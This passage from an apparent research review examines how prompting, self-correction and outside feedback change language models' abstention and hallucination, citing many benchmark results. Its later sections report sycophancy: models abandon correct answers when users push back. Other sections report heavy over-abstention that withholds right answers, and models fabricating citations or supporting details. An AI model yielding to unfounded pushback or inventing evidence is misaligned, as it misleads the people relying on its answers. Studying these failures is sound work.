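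The main experiment used 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three post-training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon gave them 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA with the threshold rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording. Half of the prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

At a threshold of 75%, that line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although under the rule it should have risen. When the prompt stated no rule, the line still raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

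Moon also reworded the rule while keeping the threshold at 75%.

| Prompt | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Rule, with a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Short paraphrase: answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Rule in the original wording | 20% |
| Rule as point penalties, with 3 points off for an error | 24% |
| Longer paraphrase: reply "I don't know" below 75%, with points for each outcome | 35% |
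| No threshold, only "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'" | 55% |
| Rule in the original wording, with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Six of these seven prompts set the same standard, yet abstention ranged from 9% to 91%. The "I abstain" line both names a reply and restricts the format, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects. But asking for brevity lowered abstention and simply permitting abstention raised it, so the effect probably comes from naming the reply. The brevity result matters in practice because many people ask chatbots for short answers.

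Individual questions provide a stricter test. If a model is too unsure to answer a question at a threshold of 50%, it should also decline at 90%. Without the "I abstain" line, models declined at a lower threshold but answered at a higher one for an average of 13.5% of questions across five thresholds, and the released version of OLMo 3 did so for 40%. A model following the rule with fixed estimates of its chances could not produce these reversals. Moon allows that stating a threshold might change a model's estimates, and that noise might add some reversals. With the line, reversals were rare, mostly because the models declined nearly everything.

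Poor self-knowledge could still have been the obstacle, so for 50 questions Moon showed the model its own answer, told it how likely that answer was to be correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, the model should answer when the threshold for answering is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. Moon scored the responses on a scale from 0, where the threshold has no effect, to 1, where decisions switch exactly where they should. The average was 0.037, whereas even a model that switched fairly gradually around the right points would score 0.22.

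Some checkpoints relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability, which makes the results for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 harder to interpret. The OLMo 3 checkpoints relied almost entirely on the stated probability and still scored only 0.04 to 0.09. The average for the 12 checkpoints rose to 0.18 when the prompt described an abstract quiz with no actual question or answer, so the models could use the threshold somewhat better in a puzzle than as a rule about their own answers.

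These experiments also show that more abstention does not prove better judgement. On 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, with a threshold of 75%, the released OLMo 3 model abstained on 88% and got the other 24 wrong. On the 500 main questions, with the "I abstain" line, it declined 483. When forced to answer those 483, it was right 32% of the time, so abstaining had withheld about 155 right answers.

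OLMo 2 32B, a larger model, is the clearest case. Without the line, it abstained on 36% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored 0.33, well above what a model that always abstains would score. The line raised its abstention rate to 98%, which would look like a success on its own, but abstaining that often cut its score to about 0.01.

Larger models can also be sensitive to wording. A threshold prompt written for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a threshold of 100%, thirteen of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions, and the researchers used the one with the highest abstention rate. Their main results for Gemma therefore come from a prompt selected for its effect, and an ordinary user's first attempt may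 have much less effect.

GPT-4o declined more questions as the threshold rose, but Moon notes that it declined 47% of them even at a threshold of 10%. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so GPT-4o should have answered every question at that threshold. Anyone who relies on such a prompt can test it on a few hundred questions with known answers by stating two different thresholds, then forcing the model to answer the questions it declined.

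### Step-by-step reasoning and requests for sources

Other instructions, the best known of which asks the model to reason step by step, try to improve the answer itself. Anh-Hoang and colleagues report that step-by-step prompts significantly reduced hallucination where a model's error rate depended on the prompt, though some errors persisted whatever the wording. They measured this dependence by how far a model's hallucination rate under each prompt was, on average, from its mean across prompts. The median was about 8 percentage points. Their models included GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, both from 2023, so the benefit may not be the same size in current systems, many of which reason before answering without being told to.

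As the previous section described, reasoning can recover facts that a model has stored but fails to recall directly. It does not seem to make a model better at acting on its uncertainty. When RiskEval tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties, the reasoning version lost fewer points than the version without reasoning, but its decisions matched its stated confidence less often (12% of the time, compared with 18%).

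Moon's small test of OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model, is consistent with this. Over 100 questions, abstention rose from 35% at a threshold of 75% to 38% at 90%. These figures count replies that ran out of space as abstentions. Such replies rose from 17% to 22%, which is more than enough to explain the increase in abstention.

Splitting the decision into separate steps looks more promising. Moon cites a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score one step at a time. The I-CALM results fit this, since asking for a confidence figure made GPT-5 mini's abstentions more selective.

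There is less evidence on requests for sources, and it is less encouraging. Asking for citations increased fabrication in Naboulsi's study of fake references. Such a request gives the model no source to read, so it may invent one. A general appeal to evidence appears safer. One of the five I-CALM principles tells the model not to make assumptions without evidence, and the five together lowered GPT-5 mini's risk from 42% to 36%. No single principle accounted for the whole effect, so we can infer little from this about what the appeal to evidence would do alone.

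### Do larger models follow thresholds better?

Moon's 12 checkpoints are small, and the ability to follow a threshold might come with size. Moon ran some of the same tests on larger models, so models of different sizes can be compared within three families.

| Model | Abstention without the line, t = 0.5 / 0.9 | Abstention with the line, t = 0.5 / 0.9 | Response when the prompt supplied the probability (0 to 1) |
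|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% / 5% | 95% / 94% | 0.01 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% / 37% | 97% / 98% | 0.25 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% / 68% | 97% / 98% | 0.09 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% / 66% | 79% / 80% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 5% | 90% / 89% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% / 19% | 63% / 66% | 0.46 |

In each family, the larger model responded more strongly when the prompt supplied the probability. This supports the idea, though the tests of the larger models used only 20 questions each. The improvement did not carry over to decisions about their own answers. Qwen3-14B responded most strongly to a supplied probability, yet its abstention with the line rose by only 3.4 points between thresholds of 50% and 90%. It had plenty of room to rise, unlike models that already abstained on more than 90% of questions. OLMo 2 32B's good score at 75% cannot come from following the threshold either, since without the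 line it abstained slightly less at 90% than at 50%.

The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study are better evidence of the effect of size, because they abstained more as the threshold rose. On the cleaned-up SimpleQA questions, none of Moon's four released small models abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%. But RiskEval found that GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and other widely used models barely responded to penalties. This may be partly because those models had to derive the threshold from the penalty, while Kalai and colleagues stated it outright. Scale and clear wording seem to help, but all four frontier models' errors still exceeded the stated limit at both 75% and 90%.

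Those four models are about a year old, and a model that knows more has fewer wrong answers to withhold. On the Artificial Analysis questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 in 100 right and 12 wrong. At a penalty of 3, those answers would earn 79 − 36 = 43 points, well above the 0 it would earn by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 9, they would earn 79 − 108 = −29. To score above 0 at that penalty, the model would have to withhold at least four of its 12 wrong answers without losing any right ones. None of these studies tested whether stating a threshold would make it do so.

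## Can a model find and correct its own errors when asked to?

Self-correction is meant to turn a wrong answer into a right one, whereas an instruction to abstain can at best turn it into "I don't know". It uses only further calls to the same model, with no new information. In the usual version, the model first answers the question. It then receives a second prompt containing the question and its answer, and writes a critique. A third prompt adds the critique, and the model writes a revised answer. Some versions merge the critique and the revision, and others repeat the cycle.

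### Two methods from 2023

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it for up to four rounds, with every earlier draft and comment kept in the prompt. This worked well when it was clear from the draft what was missing. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15% to 45%. On school maths problems, its accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When the model checks its work, it reads the same reasoning that led to the error, and an argument that looks consistent can mislead it.

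Chain-of-Verification is meant to avoid this problem. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues have the model draft an answer, list questions that would check the draft's claims, answer those questions, and rewrite the draft in light of the answers. In one example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where Clinton was born, it replied Chicago, so it left her out of the revised list.

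The main difference from Self-Refine is that the model can answer the checking questions without seeing the draft. The researchers compared a "joint" version, which puts the draft, questions and answers in one prompt, with a "factored" version, which gives each question its own prompt. A third version adds a step that explicitly compares each answer with the draft. They tested all three on biographies written by Llama 65B, an open model from 2023.

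| Version | Facts that were correct | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint (draft visible) | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Factored (draft hidden) | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Multiplying the two columns gives about 9.3 correct and 7.3 false facts per biography at the start, and 8.8 correct and 3.5 false ones at the end. The method halved the errors mostly by deleting them. On lists of people born in a given city, the best version removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones. On short questions with several parts, the method did add some right answers, and the share of correct items the model found rose from 38% to 46%.

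Open checking questions ("Where was she born?") worked better than yes/no questions ("Was she born in New York?"), because the model tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained.

### Fixing and spoiling

A revision can also make a right answer wrong. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

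final accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and revision fixes a quarter of the 20 errors. That adds 5 right answers, so revision helps only if it spoils fewer than 5 of the original 80, or 6.25%. If it spoils 5% of them, final accuracy is 81%. If it spoils 10%, final accuracy is 77%. In general, revision helps only if b < f(1 − a)/a, where a is the initial accuracy, f is the share of errors fixed, and b is the share of right answers spoiled. For the same f, this limit on b is lower when the model starts out more accurate. With an initial accuracy of 95% and a quarter of errors fixed, it is 1.3%.

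Some early studies reported large gains because their set-up kept b at zero. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that these studies used the answer key to decide when to stop. The program kept the first answer if it was right and sent it back for revision only if it was wrong. The researchers ran the same procedure with and without the key, for up to two rounds. Their tests included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

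| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

On a multiple-choice test, using the answer key to flag a model's wrong answers helps it a lot. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that picked at random from the remaining options each time its answer was flagged would fix half of its errors within two tries. That alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%.

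Huang and colleagues found that weak first prompts had also inflated the gains from self-correction. In the task with the 30 concepts, Self-Refine's feedback prompt had fuller instructions than its first prompt. When the researchers put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% in a single call, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

### Large gains from poor first answers

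Newer models do better, though how much they gain depends heavily on their starting accuracy. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built CorrectBench to compare 11 correction methods on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming, using about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine added 22 points on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but only 7 on competition maths, 5 on GSM8K and 1 on CommonSenseQA. Chain-of-Verification added 19 points on GPQA, 4 on competition maths and 6 on GSM8K, but lost 1 on CommonSenseQA. Reflexion normally uses external tools, and without them it lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points on five of the six datasets it was tested on.

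Tie and colleagues also tested Chain-of-Verification on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The method fixed 41% of the model's wrong answers overall and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones, which they considered encouraging. The results look more mixed when you combine their rates with the model's initial accuracy on each test.

| Test | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change implied by the formula |
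|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 points |
| AQUA (maths) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 points |
| HotpotQA (facts from several sources) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 points |

The method fixed the smallest share of errors on GPQA but helped most there, because the model had so many errors to fix. This gain should be treated with caution, since the average first score on GPQA across all models was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among its four options. Some first answers may have failed for a reason such as their format, which the model can fix on a second attempt without detecting any error of substance.

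The same problem affects the largest maths gain in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026). Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.4% to 43.0% after revision, which corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right answers wrong. But in CorrectBench, the same model got 82% of GSM8K questions right at the first attempt. If revision changed answers at the same rates from that starting point, it would lower the model's accuracy to about 72%.

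### Tasks whose answers are easy to check

The best evidence for self-correction comes from puzzles in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on such puzzles, other reasoning tasks and three word games. In the puzzles, known as SAT, the model has to set each variable in a formula to true or false so that every clause holds. One example has 19 variables, and so 524,288 possible answers, but anyone can check an answer by going through the formula's 40 clauses.

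The table shows accuracy before and after revision. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning, and the table covers only its multiple-choice questions.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
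| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2.5 Pro on the exam) | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

On SAT puzzles, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and each model changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the puzzles. A model that can check each clause can confirm that its answer is right and keep it.

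The exam results also look like improvement, but the models reached them differently. After revision, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on only 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly and 12% of those it had first answered incorrectly, so it was doing something close to answering afresh. Its accuracy still rose because so few of its first answers had been right. Only DeepSeek's and Flash Lite's gains were statistically significant.

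Differences among the 23 tasks in BBEH support the idea that revision helps more when answers are easier to check. Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate each task for how easy an answer is to verify and how much reasoning it takes. Tasks with higher ratings on either measure tended to gain more from revision (rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match). Averaged over the five models, revision raised scores by 16 points on logic-grid puzzles and 13 on calculations with times and dates. It lowered scores by 4 points on film recommendations and 2.5 on questions about sport.

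The BBEH gains probably have a second cause, however. On the open-answer tasks, the model had to give the exact short answer to the first prompt but could think step by step when revising. Part of the gain may come from this extra chance to reason, a problem similar to the flaw Huang and colleagues found in Self-Refine. This objection applies less to the SAT result, because the first prompt already called for an analysis of the formula. But the study did not test whether a fresh attempt using the same amount of computation would have done as well.

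### Deciding when to accept a revision

Anyone who adds a revision step to a product has to decide whether to show users the original answer or the revised one. Zhang studied this choice in 29 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using math word problems (GSM8K), yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) and questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim (Corr2Cause). Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

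Llama-3.1-70B's results show why revision went badly on BoolQ. The model corrected 35% of its wrong answers, the same share as the small Llama model did on maths, and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. But 89% of its first answers were right, so changing more than 4.2% of those to wrong ones was enough to lower its accuracy. It corrected 122 answers and got 159 wrong that had been right, which lowered accuracy by about one point.

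Zhang asked 11 models to revise the same BoolQ answers under five different instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, while pushing the models to change their answers made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

Zhang also tried a gate, a small program that decides whether to ask for a revision based on signals such as the first answer's confidence and format. The gate must be trained on questions with known answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always revising cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate left it at 56.1%.

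Qwen3-Coder's gain on Corr2Cause may not reflect better reasoning. Three other models scored exactly 84.77% at the first attempt, probably because they always gave the more common of the two answers. Qwen3-Coder would have gained about as much if it had shifted towards that answer when revising.

Zhang then chose one policy for each model and test: keep the first answer, always revise, or use the gate. The chosen policy still did worse than the first answers in 10 of 82 cases. Zhang treats the results for gates and chosen policies as exploratory, because the surviving records do not show that every gate was tested only on questions it had not learned from. There is stronger support for a simpler lesson, that before turning on a revision step, a developer should run it on questions with known answers and count separately the errors it fixes and the correct answers it spoils.

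### Models that already deliberate

The reasoning that many current models write before they reply often includes second thoughts. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of these second thoughts. They took 3,427 worked solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models, marked every point where the model reached a possible answer, and compared each answer with the next.

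After the models reached a first possible answer, more than 90% of their further reflection left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. This further reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Asking for another check therefore tends to add little. In CorrectBench, DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its first score on most tests while taking longer to answer. In Zhang's study, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 GSM8K answers but made 31 correct ones wrong, although about half of its first attempts hit a length limit before it finished reasoning. Some smaller reasoning models gained more, including a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that rose from 79.5% to 86.1% on the same problems.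 Gemini 3 Pro's results on SAT and BBEH suggest that strong models have less to gain, mainly because they have fewer errors to fix.

### Would a model that could see its error have made it?

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct an answer does not get it right the first time. This is a fair challenge, since both attempts use the same weights, but it assumes that producing an answer and checking it are equally hard, which SAT puzzles show is not always true.

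Facts can also be easier to check than to list. Recalling where a named politician was born is easier than recalling which politicians were born in Boston. When Dhuliawala and colleagues asked Llama 65B to list people born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were correct, but when they turned the names into separate checking questions, the model answered about 70% correctly.

When a model begins with a wrong answer, the explanation that follows tends to justify it. In tests designed to provoke this, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 could identify 87%.

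Models without built-in reasoning are also worse at correcting an error when it appears to be their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) inserted the same error into either the user's message or the model's own reply, and compared how often 14 such models reached the right answer. On average, their success rate was 64.5% lower when the error was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models often had the ability to correct the error but did not use it. Reasoning models showed little or no gap.

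Those errors were planted, however, and the models might never have made many of them. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. This is a minimum, because a model might catch more with a different prompt, but it suggests that the challenge from Huang and colleagues is often right in practice, even though it fails as a general rule.

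Asking a model to correct itself most often fails when the error is about a fact. A model can recheck a calculation step by step, but if its weights lack a date or consistently favour the wrong one, a checking question gives it no new information. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports tests of 14 reasoning models answering from memory. For most of them, more thinking did not consistently improve accuracy or reduce hallucinations, and it made GPT-5 mini hallucinate more. Some models invented details that supported the answers they already favoured. Chain-of-Verification did reduce false facts in biographies, but a system with web search still did better on the rarest facts.

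## How much does feedback from outside the model add?

A search engine can supply a date that isn't in the model's weights, which the model couldn't find by rechecking its own answer. Outside information can reach the model at several points. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers the question. In claim checking, the model writes a draft, software looks up each claim, and the model rewrites whatever the search results contradict. Another model can also comment on the draft, or a user can object to it. In every case the new information arrives as text in the prompt, so it helps only if the model uses it in its next answer.

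### One claim, from draft to repair

Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, built a checker that works on one sentence at a time. When they asked GPT-3.5 for an article on Rick Mahler, it began by describing Mahler as a Major League Baseball pitcher, born in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida. The system handles such a sentence in four steps:

1. To detect doubtful claims, the model lists the key items in the sentence, such as "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida". The software scores each item by the lowest probability that the model gave to any of its tokens. An average would hide some doubt, because a model that is unsure who the president is may hesitate over "Joe" but will be nearly certain of "Biden" after it.
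2. For each low-scoring item, the model writes a yes/no question, such as whether Mahler was born in Jupiter, and the software searches the web for it.
3. The model reads the search results and gives a verdict. Here it confirmed the year and rejected the birthplace.
4. The model repairs the sentence from the same search results, changing the birthplace to Austin, Texas. The repaired sentence joins the prompt, and the model writes the next one.

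The researchers checked the first five sentences of articles on 150 topics by hand. The system cut the share of sentences with errors from 47.5% to 14.5%. Much of this improvement depended on web search. With it, the checks caught 88% of the wrong items, compared with 46% when the model answered the same questions from memory. 42% of the items they flagged were correct, but these false alarms did little harm. The model repaired 57.6% of the faulty sentences that the checks flagged and introduced errors into only 3.06% of the correct ones.

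Catching 86% of faulty sentences and repairing 57.6% of those would leave errors in about 24% of sentences, so these two rates explain only part of the drop to 14.5%. The rest probably comes from making repairs during generation, because GPT-3.5 made more errors after it had already made one. Some repairs produced true but useless sentences. GPT-3.5 described Harry S. Kennedy as the 35th US president, and the repair changed the name to John F. Kennedy, who was not the subject of the article.

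*EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) added a third verdict, "not enough information". If the evidence contradicts a claim, the model corrects it. If the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim, the model rewrites the sentence. If the new version still lacks support, the system labels it "not sure" or, for a short question, abstains. A test on 183 biographies helps separate the effect of checking from that of search. The table shows the share of facts that an automated checker judged correct.

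| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No search, no checking | 71.8% | 36.8% |
| Checking from memory | 75.2% | 46.7% |
| Checking against search results | 94.5% | 76.9% |
| Search before writing, no checking | 92.7% | 79.4% |
| Search before writing and again when checking | 95.8% | 86.4% |

Checking against search results added 22.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 3.4 for checking from memory. Searching before writing did about as well as checking afterwards, and the weaker model gained most from doing both. Varshney and colleagues found a clearer advantage for checking on 50 questions that required combining facts. GPT-3.5 got 54% of them wrong on its own, 38% with search results in the prompt, and 26% when the system checked each step.

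### Another model as the checker

A company may have no documents that cover a question, but it can usually ask a second model. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) presents FINCH-ZK, a system that rewords the question in several ways and sends the versions to different models. A judge model then compares each sentence of the original answer with each of the new answers and scores it 0 if they agree, 1 if they conflict, and 0.5 if the comparison is unclear. The system averages the scores and sends doubtful sentences, with a summary of the conflict, to a model that rewrites them. Finally, a model revises the whole answer using the other models' answers.

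On the 198 science questions of GPQA-diamond, this raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8% (about 8 more questions) and Llama 4 Maverick's from 68.2% to 76.8% (about 17 more). A simple majority vote across models brought Llama to 73.7%, so much of its gain may come from access to other models' answers, some of them from stronger models.

FINCH-ZK was much less impressive at detecting errors. On 847 answers that people had labelled sentence by sentence, it found 53% of the faulty sentences, and only 46% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. Using different models also mattered less than the design suggests. When all the comparison answers came from Claude 4 Sonnet, the detection rate fell only from 53% to 52%, although false alarms became more common. Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is correct if they learned the same mistake from similar training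 text.

Feedback can also help by showing which parts of an output may be wrong. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that uses Llama 2 7B's internal signals to find statements that the model's source documents do not support. They then had the model revise 450 of its outputs. One prompt warned that the output contained hallucinations, and the other also marked the suspect words.

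Human annotators rated 45 of the outputs. They found unsupported claims in 32 of the originals (71.1%), 28 of the versions revised after a general warning (62.2%), and 25 of those revised with marked words (55.6%), so marking and the general warning differed by only three outputs. Three language models rated all 450 outputs, and their ratings gave the same order but smaller differences. In their ratings, marking the words lowered the rate by 1.6 to 3.1 points more than the warning alone.

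Even very good feedback does not guarantee a correction. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and often a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. On AIME, a hard maths competition, even the best models finished 15–25% below the accuracy they would have reached by making full use of the feedback. On multiple-choice tests, models could have found the answer by trying each option in turn, but they often repeated the same wrong one.

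Detailed feedback worked better than only telling the model that its answer was wrong. It raised Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy on AIME by 26.7 points, to 73.3%. These results are optimistic in one respect, because the program used the answer key to decide when to stop, as in early studies of self-correction.

### Can a search agent correct its own earlier error?

In ordinary use, the error is often already in the conversation when the evidence arrives. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested this with BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 questions that take several steps to research, with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They first asked four open-weight models each question without any documents. When a model answered wrongly, they used its wrong answer in new conversations with the same model, in three forms:

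- as the model's own hedged guess ("My best guess is" followed by the answer, "but I'm not sure")
- as the model's own confident answer ("The answer is" followed by the answer)
- as a claim from a user who was certain of it and asked the model to confirm it

The researchers also varied the evidence in the prompts. Some prompts had none, while others had passages on the topic without the answer, passages from relevant documents but still without the answer, or passages with the answer. For each question and type of evidence, every version of the conversation used the same passages, so any difference in the responses must come from the earlier claim or from chance. The models had no search tools at this stage. The experiment covered 709 questions and 26,665 combinations of model, question and condition.

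With the answer in the passages, three of the models nearly always corrected their own confident error.

| Model | Accuracy with no earlier claim | After its own confident error | When the user insists on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |

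Nemotron repeated the wrong answer in 27.5% of cases after its own confident statement and in 49.1% when the user insisted. When the user insisted, gpt-oss agreed with the wrong answer only 4.7% of the time, but its abstention rate rose from 0.4% to 8.3%. An evaluation that counted only repeated errors would miss most of gpt-oss's loss of accuracy.

The wording affected abstention more when the passages were on topic but lacked the answer. The next table shows the change in abstention, in percentage points, compared with the same passages and no earlier claim.

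| Model | After its own confident error | When the user insists on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −31.9 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −6.7 | +21.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.7 | +41.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Models abstained less often after a confident earlier answer, but two abstained much more often when the user was insistent. The first effect is harmful because it can replace abstentions with errors. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when the conversation contained no earlier claim, but after its own confident error, it repeated that error on 160 of them. Nemotron almost never abstained, whatever the wording.

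The design cannot show that pressure from the user caused the rise in abstention. The insistent version changes the speaker and the wording, and it also changes the task by asking the model to confirm something. A model that replies that it cannot confirm the claim counts as abstaining, even if the user's certainty had no effect on it. A separate test with search tools changed only the speaker of the hedged sentence. Qwen3.5 repeated the error 7 points more often when the sentence came from the user, and Nemotron 7 points less often, so the speaker alone had no consistent effect.

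The study has other limits. Each model answered only questions it had previously got wrong, so the question sets differ between models. Each model answered each question once per condition. Language models scored the responses, and no one independently checked the answer labels by hand.

### Corrections and objections from users

A user's objection may give the model information it lacks, or it may express only doubt. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured the value of informed objections. They had a model plant errors in good answers, for example by swapping one programming library's name for another's, and write the kind of feedback a user might give. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve the answers with or without that feedback.

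Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the planted errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 42.7% to 77.9%. With feedback from real conversations, Gemini's rate rose from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. These last figures are less reliable because the model that judged whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators. The researchers also removed complaints that reflected personal taste, such as asking for a pasta recipe to be vegan, and only about half of the complaints remained.

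Objections that add no information have much more mixed results. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" whether or not the answer was right. When Qwen3-4B had 96 tokens to respond, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Most of the gain came from having enough tokens to work through the question again.

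As with self-correction, a challenge raises accuracy only if more answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports much worse rates than Lee's. Under pushback, a Qwen model and a Llama model abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. At those rates, a challenge lowers accuracy for any model that initially gets more than about a quarter of the questions right.

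The type of question probably explains part of the difference. *Not One Belief* (2026) studied conversational question answering and found that challenges offering no alternative answer made models abandon correct answers but did not get them to fix wrong ones. Self-correction has the same weakness on questions of fact.

Large commercial models vary just as much. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with 11 of them, with and without a line of pushback, and used arithmetic problems to check whether changed answers were right. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70–91% under most of the polite challenges, and at least 84.6% of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing its working. When a user expressed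 a fairly confident opposing view, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

A single figure for how often a model changes its answer would therefore not distinguish a useful habit from a harmful one. It would also depend on what the user said. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering an alternative.

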